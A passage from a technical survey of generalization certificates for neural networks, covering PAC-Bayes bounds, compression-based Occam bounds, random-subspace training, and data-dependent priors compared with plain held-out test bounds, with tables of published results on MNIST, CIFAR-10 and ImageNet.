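| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 18.6 |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 22.3 |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 20.1 |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 11.2 | 50.3 | vacuous |

In the first network, the KL term averages about 0.01 nats per weight, so the great majority of weights stay close to the prior. The term also grows slowly with network size. Going from two layers of 300 units to two of 1,200 multiplies the number of weights by seven but the KL term by only 1.5.

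The random-label run shows that the bound depends on what the network has learned, which no bound based on the architecture alone can do. The KL term is 39 times as large as for the same architecture with true labels. Dziugaite and Roy report a bound of 135% for this run, which is the square-root term by itself. Exact inversion would give about 99%, which is also useless because guessing is wrong half the time. The optimisation did not find the best Q, which would have ignored the labels and had a training error of nearly 50% and a KL term of nearly zero.

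The bounds on true labels are still five to seven times the error that the random networks made on test images, and held-out data would have given a limit of about 3% with far less work. Dziugaite and Roy wanted to explain why networks generalize, and for that purpose any bound well below 50% was progress. The case for using these bounds as certificates is weaker, and their main advantage is that all 55,000 images served both to train the network and to certify it.

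### What the bound says about a single network

Most users want a fixed network that always gives the same answer for the same image. We can't get a bound for one by shrinking the noise to zero, because the term −ln(sᵢ/λ) then goes to infinity. Noise a hundred times narrower than the prior's already adds about 4.1 nats per weight, or 1.9 million nats for 471,000 weights, while the sample has only 55,000 images.

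Using the random network reduces accuracy. The first network in the table misclassified 3.4% of test images with noise in its weights and 1.8% as originally trained. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) reports a much larger difference for networks trained on all ten MNIST digits by minimising such bounds. The most accurate of these misclassified 16.3% of test images with random weights, the only version the certificate covered, and 9.6% with the centre of Q as fixed weights.

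A majority vote over many draws of the weights is almost deterministic. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the draws are wrong, so the vote's risk is at most 2R(Q). In the worked example, this limit would be 30%, although a vote is usually wrong less often than a single draw.

Another possibility is to draw one set of weights and keep it. The proof above can be adapted to this case by applying Markov's inequality to the joint draw of S and h before taking any average over Q. With probability at least 1 − δ over both draws,

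kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) ≤ [ln(q(h)/p(h)) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

The log ratio of the densities at h replaces the KL term, which is the average of that log ratio. If Q is nowhere wider than P, the standard deviation of the log ratio is at most √(2·KL(Q‖P)), or 100 nats in the worked example, so the bound changes by only a few tenths of a percentage point. The bound also takes little compute to evaluate, because R̂(h) requires only one pass over the sample. García-Pérez and colleagues trace single-draw guarantees to two 2007 works, one by Catoni and one by Blanchard and Fleuret.

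This version also requires the prover to draw h honestly from Q, though the prover may still choose Q freely. If the prover redraws until it finds a network that happens to fit S unusually well, the inequality no longer applies. The user also receives a noisy copy of the trained network rather than the trained network itself.

The bound gives no guarantee for the trained weights without further assumptions. Dziugaite and Roy found that these weights lay closer to the centre of Q than any of 10,000 random draws. In several hundred thousand dimensions, almost all draws lie at about the same distance from the centre, so the trained network is not a typical draw and a bound on the average need not apply to it. Dziugaite and Roy remark that returning to a deterministic network "may require additional structure". Nagarajan and Kolter give an example in which the usual conversions fail, which suggests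 that the difficulty is real.

### Removing waste from the KL term

Like reordering, rescaling is a symmetry that can inflate the KL term. In a ReLU network, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive factor and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor without changing any answer. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, illustrate this with a single unit that computes w₂·max(w₁x, 0). The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) define the same function, but under a prior centred on zero with variance 1, the distance part of the KL term is 1 nat for the first pair and 50 nats for the second. Two provers whose networks compute the same function could therefore get very different certificates.

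The remedy needs no new statistical assumption, because the theorem holds for all Q at once. The prover may therefore rescale Q after training, provided that the functions stay the same, and use the smaller KL term. Rouchouse and colleagues adjust one hidden unit at a time, using a formula for its best factor. They prove that this converges to the unique best rescaling if the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero. They also show that measuring the divergence in a representation that does not depend on scale would never give a larger value, and in theory it could give a smaller one. However, computing that divergence is infeasible for realistic networks, because it involves products of many Gaussian weights, and different paths share some of those weights.

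Rouchouse and colleagues tested the method on MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and on a convolutional network with 5.2 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. Rescaling typically made the KL term about four times smaller and halved the bound, roughly, and it made some vacuous bounds nonvacuous. If the KL term in the worked example also shrank fourfold, the bound would fall from 15.0% to 7.6%. But that example has less excess KL to remove, because Dziugaite and Roy had already tuned each variance and centred the prior on the starting weights, whereas Rouchouse and colleagues gave all weights the same noise and centred the prior on zero. How much rescaling would improve Dziugaite and Roy's bound is an open question.

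### Better formulas for training

García-Pérez and colleagues worked on the other shortcut, which replaces the exact bound with a formula that gradient descent can minimize. They proved two new relaxations of Maurer's bound. The table applies these and three older ones to the worked example and to a case with many errors, similar to their CIFAR-10 results. In the formulas, a stands for R̂(Q).

| Relaxation | Upper limit on R(Q) | a = 2.8%, K = 0.0835 | a = 58.7%, K = 0.051 |
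|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root form | a + √(K/2) | 23.2% | 74.7% |
| Quadratic | (√(a + K/2) + √(K/2))² | 21.9% | 88.8% |
| Tolstikhin and Seldin | a + 2K + √(2aK) | 26.3% | 93.4% |
| New, from the quadratic | (√(a + K(1 − a)/2) + √(K(1 − a)/2))² | 21.5% | 76.7% |
| New, from Tolstikhin and Seldin | a + K + √(2aK) | 18.0% | 88.3% |
| Exact inversion | none | 15.0% | 73.5% |

These formulas are useful during training, where their slopes determine how the optimiser trades errors against the KL term. They are unnecessary for the final certificate, because a few Newton steps give the exact value of the bound. García-Pérez and colleagues also derived the slope of the exact bound, so training can minimise it directly.

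On ten-class MNIST, with 600 units in each hidden layer, training on the quadratic formula gave a certificate of 42.5%, and training on the new formula, a + K + √(2aK), gave 33.5%. Using the exact slope gave 35.6%. This was worse than the new formula because training minimised a smooth substitute for the error rate, and the new formula's bias happened to offset part of the mismatch between the substitute and the error rate. When García-Pérez and colleagues corrected for the mismatch, the three certificates were 34.5%, 32.9% and 32.5%. When they instead multiplied the KL term by a tuned coefficient, all three were 31.5%. So most of the gain comes from balancing errors and the KL term correctly, which the old formula can also do once one coefficient is tuned.

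These figures cast doubt on the much lower bound of about 2.3% that Rivasplata and colleagues had reported on MNIST, also with three hidden layers of 600 units and a prior centred on the random starting weights. García-Pérez and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. Until someone reproduces the 2.3%, it would be unwise to assume this method can achieve it. Most tight PAC-Bayes certificates since then use a prior trained on part of the data.

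On CIFAR-10, a four-layer convolutional network with only 9,946 weights had a certificate of 84.1% with the quadratic formula and 73.8% with the exact slope. García-Pérez and colleagues believe these are the first nonvacuous bounds for neural networks on this dataset without a data-dependent prior. Guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so the network has provably learned something, but the guarantee is too weak for almost any practical use. With 315,722 weights, the best certificate was slightly worse, at 75.8%. For larger models, the optimisation reached a KL term of zero, leaving Q equal to P and learning nothing, because any step away from the prior increased the KL term's contribution to the bound by more than it reduced the error term's. García-Pérez and colleagues attribute this to the KL term growing with the number of weights, even when far fewer numbers would be enough to describe what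 the network does.

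## Computing a bound by compressing a network

To compute a compression bound, the prover compresses the trained network into as short a file as possible and uses the file's length in place of the KL term. The resulting bound applies to a single fixed network, with no noise in its weights.

### From code lengths to a bound

A code gives each network h in some collection its own string of L(h) bits, from which a decoder can rebuild h. Both parties must fix the decoder before the prover sees the sample. The code is prefix-free if no codeword is the beginning of another, so that the decoder can tell where each one ends. Kraft's inequality states that the lengths of such a code satisfy

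Σ 2^(−L(h)) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all networks in the collection. To see why, toss a fair coin endlessly and write down 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The sequence begins with the codeword of h with probability 2^(−L(h)). It can't begin with two different codewords, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. The probabilities therefore belong to events that exclude one another, and their sum is at most 1.

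This means that 2^(−L(h)) can serve as the weight P(h) in Langford's weighted list bound, which rests on the union bound. Its complexity term ln(1/P(h)) becomes L(h) ln 2, so with probability at least 1 − δ, for all h in the collection at once,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

This is the Occam bound. The name comes from a 1987 paper by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, whose theorem *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) restates. Their version is for classifiers with no training errors, and it is tighter in that case. A network with a population risk above ε gets all n examples right with probability at most e^(−εn), so the limit becomes (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, without the square root. (Learning theorists also speak of "sample compression", in which the learner keeps a few training examples and rebuilds the classifier from those. That is a different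 technique.)

The Occam bound is also a PAC-Bayes bound, as Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, point out. Let the prior be P(h) = 2^(−L(h))/Z, where Z is the sum in Kraft's inequality, and let the posterior Q always produce the same network h. Then

KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)) = L(h) ln 2 + ln Z ≤ L(h) ln 2.

Unlike a Gaussian prior, this prior gives positive probability to every network that the decoder can produce, so the KL term is finite even when the posterior has no noise. But the weights must take values that the code can express, so all the methods below round them.

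Conversely, any probability distribution P over networks defines a prefix-free code whose codeword lengths are −log₂ P(h), rounded up. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that these lengths are optimal to within one bit. Choosing a code is therefore the same as choosing a prior. A compression scheme gives short codewords to the networks its designer considers likely, and the bound is good if training produces one of them.

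### How short the code must be

Take n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, and suppose that a network misclassifies 20% of the training pictures. If its code is 8,000 bits long, the numerator is 5,545 + 3 = 5,548 nats, and

0.20 + √(5,548/100,000) = 0.436, or 43.6%.

With a code of 100,000 bits, about 12 KB (1 KB is 8,192 bits throughout), the added term is 83 percentage points and the bound is 103%, which is vacuous. The bound reaches 100% when the added term is 80 points, at about 92,300 bits, or about 1.85 bits per training example. A network with 25 million 32-bit weights would have to shrink almost 9,000-fold before the bound fell below 100%.

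Inverting the binary kl also tightens these bounds. For the Occam bound, the right-hand side is K = (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, and they fall to 42.2% and 90.3%. The second is now below 100%, but still no better than guessing among ten classes.

Memorising the sample does not avoid this. A lookup table must list all 50,000 labels, which takes about 166,000 bits. With zero training errors, inverting the binary kl gives an error bound of 1 − e^(−K). For a code of this length, the bound is 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

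Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, prove that no encoding is likely to shorten random labels by much. There are so few short strings that at most a fraction 2^(1−c) of all labellings can be shortened by c bits. A network that fits random labels perfectly is a description of those labels, so its code must almost always be about as long as the list of labels. When they shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, their bound was 100% at every level of compression they tried.

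### Compressing by random projection

*Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) uses a property of trained networks to derive how much they can be compressed. The prover and the decoder share random matrices M₁, …, M_k with entries of +1 and −1, fixed before anyone sees the data. For each layer with weight matrix A, the prover computes the inner product of A with each Mᵢ and sends only these k numbers. The decoder multiplies each number by the corresponding Mᵢ and averages the results. The average equals A plus an error that behaves much like random noise and shrinks as k grows.

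Trained networks tolerate this kind of noise well. When Arora and colleagues injected noise into one layer of VGG-19, an image network, the disturbance faded quickly in the layers above it. The prover can therefore use a small k. If the compressed network's outputs stay within γ of the original's on every training example, the compressed network's population risk is at most the share of S on which the original has a margin of at most γ, plus a term of order √(q ln r / n), where q is the total number of values sent and r is the number of settings each can take.

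The VGG-19 network had no training errors on CIFAR-10 and a validation accuracy of 92.45%. In the later layers that Arora and colleagues list, the theorem needed only 1% to 3% as many numbers as there were weights. But in the sixth layer it needed about 3.5 million numbers, six times the layer's 590,000 weights. Even at one bit per number, that layer alone would bring the added term in the Occam bound to about 490%, which makes the bound useless as a certificate. The true bound is worse, because Arora and colleagues left out constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on depth. The result was still a large improvement on the norm-based bounds, the best of which came to about 10^15 by the same count.

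### Pruning and quantisation

Zhou and colleagues took a more practical approach by compressing trained networks with methods engineers had developed for phones and other small devices, then measuring the size of the compressed networks. The procedure has three steps.

1. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero and trains the others further to recover the lost accuracy.
2. Quantisation groups the surviving weights into clusters and replaces each weight with the centre of its cluster. Further training adjusts the centres, which form a short codebook.
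3. The encoder writes down the codebook, the positions of the surviving weights, and for each of them the number of its codebook entry.

The MNIST experiment used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 431,000 weights. Compression kept 1.5% of the weights and allowed 16 codebook entries per layer, so each surviving weight takes 4 bits and the values need about 3.2 KB in total. The whole code took 8.1 KB, and most of the remainder must have recorded which weights survived.

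Such a code still specifies the weights more precisely than necessary. Zhou and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the surviving weights and replaced the prior with a mixture of Gaussians centred on the networks the code can express. This lowered the KL term by the equivalent of 1.88 KB, to an effective size of 6.23 KB, and gave a bound of 46%. However, the certificate then covers a network with random weights again, which loses the main convenience of the Occam bound.

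The first nonvacuous bound for a realistic network on ImageNet came from compressing a MobileNet, an architecture designed to be small. The original network took up 5.93 MB. Pruning two thirds of its weights and quantising the rest gave a code 452 KB long, and the noise adjustment reduced this to an effective 350 KB. With noise in its weights, the network classified 65% of the training pictures correctly. The bound on its error was 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes. For top-5 error, which counts an answer as wrong only if the correct class is not among the network's five best guesses, the bound was 89%, compared with 99.5% for random guessing.

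This result depends on the choice of formula. An effective size of 350 KB is 2.24 bits per training picture, and the square-root form would give an error bound of 123%. Zhou and colleagues got 96.5% by using a bound by Catoni that is much tighter when the KL term is large compared with n. Inverting the binary kl gives the same figure.

Zhou and colleagues also applied the plain Occam bound to SqueezeNet, which other researchers had already compressed to 0.47 MB. This bound, which needs no noise, was 98.6%. They could not get a nonvacuous bound for larger networks such as AlexNet, which has 61 million weights. They estimated that a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would have to fit into about 30 KB to get a useful certificate. Inverting the binary kl for that case gives a bound of about 32%, close to the true error of 30%.

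### Training in a random subspace

Most of LeNet-5's code recorded positions. Lotfi and colleagues avoided this cost by restricting training from the start. They wrote the network's weights as

w = w₀ + Gz,

where w₀ is the random starting point, G is a random matrix that stays fixed, and z is a vector of d adjustable numbers. Training changes only z, so the network moves within a d-dimensional slice of the space of all weights. The decoder can regenerate w₀ and G from a random seed, and the code only has to describe z. Li and colleagues had introduced this kind of training in 2018 to measure how many dimensions a task needs. Because d can be any number, the prover can choose how much accuracy to buy with a longer code.

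For a network with a million weights and d = 3,500, a full matrix G would have 3.5 billion entries. Lotfi and colleagues instead built G as the Kronecker product of two much smaller random matrices, which consists of every product of an entry of one with an entry of the other. In this example, each smaller matrix would be about 1,000 by 59. Training worked about as well and ran much faster.

They then quantised z. Each of its coordinates may take one of r values, and further training adjusts both the coordinates and the r values. Rounding has no useful slope, because a small change in a coordinate usually leaves its rounded value the same. The optimiser therefore treats the rounding step as if it passed changes straight through. Finally, arithmetic coding gives fewer bits to the values that occur more often. If H is the entropy of their frequencies, in bits, the code length is at most

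⌈d·H⌉ + r(16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) + 2.

The first term is the number of bits used to encode the coordinates. The second is the number used to store each of the r values as a 16-bit number, along with a count of how often it occurs. The best CIFAR-10 network used d = 3,500 and r = 7. The entropy of seven values is at most log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, so the code is at most 9,826 + 196 + 2 = 10,024 bits long. This is 1.2 KB, the size that Lotfi and colleagues report. Storing each coordinate in a fixed 3 bits would have taken only slightly more space, so almost all of the compression comes from the subspace.

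### What else the prover must pay for

The decoder needs more than z. If the prover chose d and r after looking at the results, the code must include those choices too. Lotfi and colleagues searched over up to 18 values for the dimension, 5 for the number of levels, 4 for the learning rate and 2 ways of initialising the levels. That makes up to 720 combinations, so specifying one takes up to 9.5 bits. The code doesn't strictly need to include the learning rate or the initialisation, because the decoder can rebuild the network without them and the bound holds for every network in the collection at once.

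The seed determines w₀ and G, and when Lotfi and colleagues repeated their computation ten times, the bounds for networks trained from scratch varied by about half a percentage point. A prover who runs ten seeds and submits the best result must add another 3.3 bits to the compressed size. Lotfi and colleagues also chose a small convolutional network after finding that it gave better bounds than the alternatives, and a strict verifier would count bits for that choice too. Zhou and colleagues rounded continuous settings, such as the width of the prior, to 32-bit numbers and counted those bits.

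An ordinary compressed file is not prefix-free, so the prover must also count the bits needed to record its length. Zhou and colleagues added a fixed 72 bits for this. Lotfi and colleagues added 2 log₂ L bits for a file of L bits, or about 26 bits for a file of 8,000 bits. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which applies the same construction to language models, uses the Elias delta code, which would take 19 bits for the same file.

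All these extra bits have little effect. Even 100 of them would raise the 43.6% in the worked example by only 0.15 percentage points. Accepting a decoder written after the data arrived would be a far more serious mistake, because the bound does not include the decoder's length and a dishonest prover could hide information in it.

### Bounds with and without a data-dependent prior

The table gives the results of Lotfi and colleagues for δ = 0.05, with all bounds as error rates in percent. For the pruning column, they replaced the random subspace with pruning and left the other steps unchanged. For the transfer column, w₀ came from a network trained on another dataset, named in brackets.

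| Dataset | Code (KB) | Bound | Bound with pruning | Bound with transfer | Bound with data-dependent prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 | 11.6 | 47.9 | 9.0 (SVHN) | 1.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.8 | 32.8 | 54.9 | 28.2 (CIFAR-10) | 10.1 |
| SVHN | 1.3 | 36.1 | 74.4 | 29.1 (ImageNet) | 8.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 | 58.2 | 100.0 | 35.1 (ImageNet) | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 | 94.6 | 99.9 | 81.3 (ImageNet) | 44.4 |
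| ImageNet | 46.3 | 93.5 | – | – | 40.9 |

FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing, SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. For ImageNet, the paper gives 94.1% in its text but 93.5% in its tables.

Most of the progress since Zhou and colleagues comes from the subspace. On MNIST, the pruned network's code took 6.5 KB, compared with 0.4 KB for the subspace network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped sharply once pruning had removed about half of the weights, and the code still took 57.8 KB. The 58.2% bound for CIFAR-10 is also older and lower than the 73.8% of García-Pérez and colleagues, so their claim to the first nonvacuous bounds on this dataset without a data-dependent prior can hold only for networks with random weights.

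Transfer learning lowers the bound because a pretrained network needs less adjustment. The decoder contains the pretrained weights, so they don't add to the network's compressed length, however many there are. The bound is valid as long as the pretraining data are independent of S, which the verifier has to establish.

A data-dependent prior uses the same idea within one dataset. Lotfi and colleagues trained w₀ on 50% or 80% of the examples and computed the bound on the rest, for which w₀ counts as fixed in advance. The best bounds, shown in the last column, all came from d = 0, so the second stage of training changed nothing and the code recorded little more than the choice of d. As they acknowledge, such a bound is essentially a test on held-out examples. They argue, fairly, that only the data-independent bounds help explain why networks generalize, but a recipient who only wants assurance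 about one network has no reason to prefer a bound of 58.2% to one of 16.6%.

Their method also favours small networks. Larger networks compressed by a greater factor, but the compressed code still grew slowly with network size, which made the bound worse. The network with the best bound on CIFAR-10 had only slightly more weights than there were training pictures, although larger networks tend to generalize better in practice. Lotfi and colleagues suspect that better compression would remove this discrepancy. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, report that a code describing the training process instead of the final weights does remove it for language models.

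### The network that the bound leaves out

The Occam bound applies only to the network that the decoder produces, but a company that trains a large network will usually want to deploy the original rather than a heavily compressed version. Arora and colleagues state this limitation for their own bound, and Lotfi and colleagues list it as an open question.

Call the original network f and the compressed one g. The gap between the two risks of f splits into two parts:

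R(f) − R̂(f) = [R(g) − R̂(g)] + [(R(f) − R(g)) − (R̂(f) − R̂(g))].

The first bracket is small if g has a short code. The second is small if f and g differ about as much on new pictures as they do on the sample. The prover can check that f and g agree on the sample, but f was trained on those pictures, so the two might differ more on new ones. A bound on the second bracket that holds for every possible f would again depend on the full complexity of the original family.

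Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression Based Bound for Non-Compressed Network*, reduce this problem by considering only pairs of networks whose outputs are close on average. One of their assumptions is that the loss changes no faster than the network's output, which excludes the error rate. To get small values, they also assume that each weight matrix is nearly low rank, meaning it stretches its inputs strongly in only a few directions. The main term then grows with the number of units instead of the number of weights. An MNIST network with three hidden layers of 600 units has about 2,600 units, counting its inputs, but 1.2 million weights.

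The low-rank assumption is essential because Nagarajan and Kolter's example shows that uniform convergence can't extend a bound from g to f for networks in general. Even under this assumption, nobody can compute a certificate from the bound, because it contains a constant that Suzuki and colleagues do not specify. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) uses another method to extend the bounds of Arora and colleagues to the original network. Those bounds were already vacuous for VGG-19, so extending them does not by itself give a useful bound.

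We could deploy g itself. It is an ordinary deterministic network and its certificate applies to it exactly, but it is less accurate than the original network. We can estimate g's training error from the code length and the bound by reversing the binary kl inversion. For the data-independent bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, this gives about 4% on MNIST, about 32% on CIFAR-10 and somewhat over 70% on ImageNet. The error on new pictures is unlikely to be lower. The uncompressed VGG-19 of Arora and colleagues misclassified 7.6% of the CIFAR-10 validation pictures, so a user who deployed the certified network for that task would have to accept roughly four times as many errors.

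A smaller error bound doesn't guarantee a better network. On ImageNet, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound three percentage points below the 96.5% of Zhou and colleagues, but their network misclassified most of its training images. The pruned network of Zhou and colleagues classified 60% of the validation images correctly, and almost any user would prefer it despite its weaker certificate. The compromise is most attractive with transfer learning. The certified CIFAR-10 network, which started from ImageNet weights, had an estimated training error of 14% and an error bound of 35.1%, with a code of 1 KB.

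## Using part of the data for the prior or for a plain test

Most of the KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound measures how far training moved the weights from their random start. The prover can remove that part of the term by training the prior on examples that the bound does not use. The resulting certified error bounds are far lower, but a plain test on held-out examples also relies on data not used in training, and it is much simpler.

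### Training the prior

The prover splits the sample S into two parts, S₁ and S₂, where S₂ has n₂ examples, then trains a network on S₁ and centres the prior P on its weights. Because P does not depend on S₂, the PAC-Bayes theorem still applies, with the empirical risk measured on S₂ alone and n₂ in place of n. The posterior Q may depend on every example, so the prover can continue training from those weights on all of S.

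With a learned prior, Q starts at a network that already classifies well, so further training need not move it far, and the KL term stays small. However, the bound then uses a smaller sample. If S₂ is half of S, the split tightens the bound roughly when it reduces the KL term by more than half.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared training objectives based on the square-root form, the quadratic form and a third relaxation with an adjustable number λ between 0 and 2:

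R(Q) ≤ (R̂(Q) + K/λ) / (1 − λ/2),

where K is the right-hand side of the theorem. This holds for all such λ at once, so training can adjust λ for free. During training, they replaced the error count with the cross-entropy loss, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They computed the final certificates by inverting the binary kl, with a total failure probability of 3.5%.

On MNIST, the learned prior used 30,000 of the 60,000 training images, and the certificate used the other 30,000. On CIFAR-10, the prior used 25,000 or 35,000 of the 50,000 images. The table gives error rates in percent for two MNIST networks and the deepest CIFAR-10 network, which has 15 layers and about 13 million weights. The last column is the test error of the network at the centre of the prior, before any further training.

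| Data and network | Images for prior | Objective | Certificate | Test error of Q | Test error of prior's centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0 | Quadratic | 31.55 | 9.21 | 87.92 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 30,000 | Quadratic | 2.79 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0 | Quadratic | 21.65 | 5.13 | 94.78 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 30,000 | Quadratic | 1.55 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
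| CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | Quadratic | 21.74 | 16.68 | 16.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | Square-root | 19.54 | 16.86 | 16.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | λ | 27.07 | 16.18 | 16.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35,000 | Quadratic | 18.06 | 14.63 | 14.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35,000 | Square-root | 16.67 | 14.75 | 14.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35,000 | λ | 21.21 | 14.37 | 14.90 |

For the fully connected network, the learned prior reduced the KL term from about 8,300 nats to a few dozen. On CIFAR-10, the square-root objective gave the lowest certificates because it kept Q closest to the prior. The λ objective let Q move further from it, which slightly improved the test error but made the certificate several points worse.

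Rivasplata and colleagues had earlier reported 2.3% for a similar network with a random prior. The 31.55% for a random prior here is further reason to doubt that figure, since two of the earlier paper's three authors also worked on this one.

The certificates for learned priors seem slightly too low. For the CIFAR-10 certificate of 16.67%, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues list a training error of 15.48% and a KL term of 0.0003 nats per example. With n₂ = 15,000, these values give about 17.1% under the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem. They give the published figure only if n₂ is set to 50,000, the full number of images, and the same is true of several other rows. If the paper also divided the KL column by 50,000, the certificate should be about 17.6%. On MNIST the discrepancy is at most a few tenths of a percentage point.

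### The plain test

A prover could also stop after training on S₁ and use S₂ as a test set. The network is then fixed before anyone looks at S₂, so a bound for a single fixed model is enough. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) restates two bounds for this case from Langford's tutorial. Suppose the network makes k errors on m test examples.

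- The binomial tail bound is the largest error rate p at which k or fewer errors would still occur with probability at least δ. No test-set bound based on the number of errors is tighter.
- The Chernoff bound is the largest p for which kl(k/m‖p) is at most ln(1/δ)/m. It is a little looser but also covers losses between 0 and 1.

If a network makes 300 errors on 10,000 held-out images (3%) and δ = 0.05, the Chernoff bound on its error rate is 3.4%, the binomial tail bound is 3.3%, and Hoeffding's inequality gives 4.2%. The calculation does not use the number of weights, so the result is the same for a network of any size. The bound applies to the deterministic network that the user will run, and the verifier only needs the network's answers on the test images.

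PAC-Bayes with a learned prior includes this test as a special case. If Q equals P, the KL term is zero, and the PAC-Bayes bound is the Chernoff bound with an extra ln(2√n₂) in the numerator.

### Is the learned prior worth the trouble?

García-Pérez and colleagues left learned priors out of their study because, they argue, on tasks such as CIFAR-10 learning the prior from part of the data amounts to a train/test split with the added complexity of PAC-Bayes. They cite results from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, in which the posterior Q hardly moved from the prior and performed no better than the prior.

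In the published results, the CIFAR-10 prior trained on 35,000 images misclassified 14.90% of the standard test images. If its error on the 15,000 images in S₂ was the same, then at the same 3.5% failure probability, the binomial tail bound for this fixed network is about 15.4%. That is lower than the best PAC-Bayes certificate of 16.67%, and it doesn't require noise in the weights or 150,000 random draws. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the same calculation gives about 1.15%, compared with 1.55% for the PAC-Bayes certificate.

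The statement that performance did not improve is a little too strong. For a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network whose prior used half of the data, the λ objective lowered the test error from 25.2% to 23.1%. But it gave a certificate of 37.3%, compared with 29.0% for the square-root objective, which left the test error at 25.4%. The bound added a large penalty for what the network learned in the second stage of training, so the objection is largely right for these experiments. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, who studied learned priors in 2021, also concede that a test set would give tighter bounds, as Foong and colleagues report.

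The usual defense of a learned prior is that it lets the final network train on all the data, whereas a plain test withholds some. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also trained the 15-layer network conventionally on 95% of the CIFAR-10 images and got a test error of 14.1%. Withholding 30% of the images therefore raised the test error by about 0.8 percentage points, and the λ objective removed about 0.5 points of that increase.

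But a plain test does not need 15,000 images. For a network with an error of 14.1%, a fresh test set of 2,500 images would give a bound of about 15.4%. A prover with 50,000 labelled images can thus train on nearly all of them and still get a better certificate from a plain test. (If the prover then retrains on everything, the certificate does not cover the new network.)

### When labelled examples are scarce

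If there are only 30 labelled examples, withholding half of them could ruin the classifier. Foong and colleagues asked how tight each kind of bound could be on such small data sets if everything about it were tuned. They generated simple tasks with data sets of 30 or 60 points on a line, each labelled yes or no. For each bound, they used 80,000 practice tasks to train a neural network that turns a data set into a classifier, aiming to make that bound as low as possible on average. For PAC-Bayes, they also tuned the prior and the form of the bound. They compared the bounds on 1,024 new tasks, with δ = 0.1.

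The best PAC-Bayes bounds, with a prior trained on 40% of the points, were slightly lower than any Chernoff test-set bound. The binomial tail bound was lower still, with 40% of the points for training and 60% for testing. However, the classifiers with this lowest bound had roughly twice the true error of the PAC-Bayes classifiers at the same split. A user who needs the lowest guaranteed error would choose the classifier with the binomial tail bound, while one who only wants few errors would choose the PAC-Bayes classifier.

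Part of the gap comes from the proof of the PAC-Bayes theorem. One can replace the binary kl in the theorem with any convex function that compares the two risks, if the logarithmic term changes to match. Foong and colleagues proved that no such function gives a tighter bound on average than the kl bound with its ln(2√n) term removed. Nobody has shown that this shortened bound is valid in general. Even if it is, when Q equals P it is the same as the Chernoff bound, which is looser than the binomial tail bound.

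These differences are large for small samples and nearly disappear with tens of thousands of examples. With one error on 18 test points and δ = 0.1, the binomial tail bound is 20%, the Chernoff bound is 24%, and the PAC-Bayes-kl bound with Q equal to P is 35%.

The experiment favoured PAC-Bayes in one respect, because it tuned the prior on 80,000 practice tasks, which real users do not have. However, results on one-dimensional problems may not carry over to photographs. Foong and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison by Langford on real data sets of about 145 examples, in which test-set bounds were again tighter.

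Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, report a case more favourable to learned priors. They started with seven versions of an 88-million-weight image network, each trained for a different task, and used 100 labelled images to learn only how to mix them for a new task. The most flexible method chose 196 mixing weights, one for each layer of each version. The table shows this method's error rates in percent, with and without a learned prior. Both columns of bounds come from training that took the bound into account.

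| New task | Bound, fixed prior | Bound, learned prior | Test error, learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 74.4 | 48.3 | 33.3 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 81.9 | 86.1 | 54.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 75.4 | 59.4 | 30.9 |
| MNIST (digits) | 53.2 | 30.9 | 11.7 |
| DTD (textures) | 66.3 | 75.5 | 56.7 |

The learned prior lowered the bound on three of the five tasks and raised it by 4 and 9 points on the other two. In a separate comparison, Kim and colleagues found that a learned prior usually gave a better certificate than training on half of the examples and testing on the rest. They describe the test-set bound as a Chernoff bound, so the tighter binomial tail bound might have reversed some of these results. Their comparison is still the best evidence that a learned prior can beat a plain split, though it left only seven mixing weights to learn.

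### How test sets wear out

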